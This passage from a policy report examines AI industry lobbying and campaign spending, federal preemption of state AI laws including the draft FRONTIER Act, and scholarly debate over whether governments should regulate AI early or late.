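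### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Both were still small lobbyists by Washington standards. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, although that covered all its lobbying, including on privacy and tax.

Campaign money was soon much larger than these sums. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The AI industry therefore funded both sides of the midterm campaign, in unequal amounts.

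These are early commitments, not final totals. Baumgartner's study of 98 lobbying fights also gives reason not to assume that the richer side wins. Money may matter more in an election than in a dispute over one bill, because a legislator who fears a well-funded opponent may never propose the bill.

### Could preemption become the entrenched rule?

Companies can also come to depend on a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. State officials from both parties objected, an attempt to compromise on five years failed, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

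In December 2025 Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. He used a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, tied some broadband funding to states' AI policies, and criticised Colorado's act by name. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but that would not restore any part of a law that a state had already repealed to avoid a lawsuit.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, Roll Call reports. California would have lost a law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Its frontier safety rules, like those of New York and Illinois, would have become federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign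 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that it would turn minimum protections into a maximum while the technology was changing quickly.

A three-year limit is much easier to reverse than a ten-year one if companies believe it will end. If preemption saves a company $20 million a year, then at a 5 percent discount rate, three years of savings are worth about $54 million and ten years about $154 million. But if the company expects an 80 percent chance that Congress will renew the three-year limit each time it expires, the protection is worth about $176 million, more than a ten-year ban that is certain to end. Repeated renewal is a real possibility, since Congress renewed the research tax credit about 16 times.

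The draft would at least have kept some state officials involved in enforcing AI rules. A complete ban could leave states without the staff to write or enforce a law by the time they regained that power.

### When should governments act?

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the law professors Dickinson and Frazier (2025) think lawmakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, businesses reorganise around it, and the people who handle compliance come to favour keeping it. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and manufacturers put potentially toxic flame retardants in sofas across the country.

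Dickinson adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that early rules tend to protect large companies. When Mississippi required social media companies to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson and Frazier would rather let courts apply existing law to harms such as defamation and defective products. If legislators must act, the two recommend sunset clauses, compulsory reviews and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the government can enforce it.

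The events in Colorado and Brussels count against the strongest version of this argument, because legislators changed their minds before much damage was done. They also show a problem with sunrise clauses. If a law takes effect only when the government is ready, its opponents gain by delaying the government's preparations. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus was close to a sunrise clause, since the high-risk duties would have started after the standards were ready, subject to a final deadline.

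Others think waiting is the greater danger. Wallach and Skladany, cited earlier on Collingridge's dilemma, expect companies to become harder to regulate as they grow richer and more people depend on their products. Freitas-Groff's finding that narrow defeats at the ballot last about as long as narrow victories gives this view some support. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold in a year, but this is weaker evidence because legislators were also proposing far more AI bills. Power over a young industry can also shift quickly, and in 2022 few people would have named OpenAI among the companies a legislature had to fear.

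Winter and Bullock think governments should prepare now to regulate AI, though they accept that rules are hard to change and that governments predict technology badly. Hiring experts and building secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may regulate in a panic. They would avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing. They would also let an agency define "frontier" models and update the definition. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

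This is probably the most attractive of the three positions for someone who is unsure how dangerous AI will become. It requires little of companies, and what the government learns would be useful whether it later tightened the rules or dropped them. Critics who worry about industry power can fairly reply that reports do not stop a company from growing. The proposal is also politically weak. The 2023 order's reporting rule was very light, but it disappeared because it rested on a president's signature and no company had a reason to defend it. Congress could put such duties in a statute, as a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers would do. That would make them harder for the next president to remove, but also harder to correct if they turned out to be wrong.
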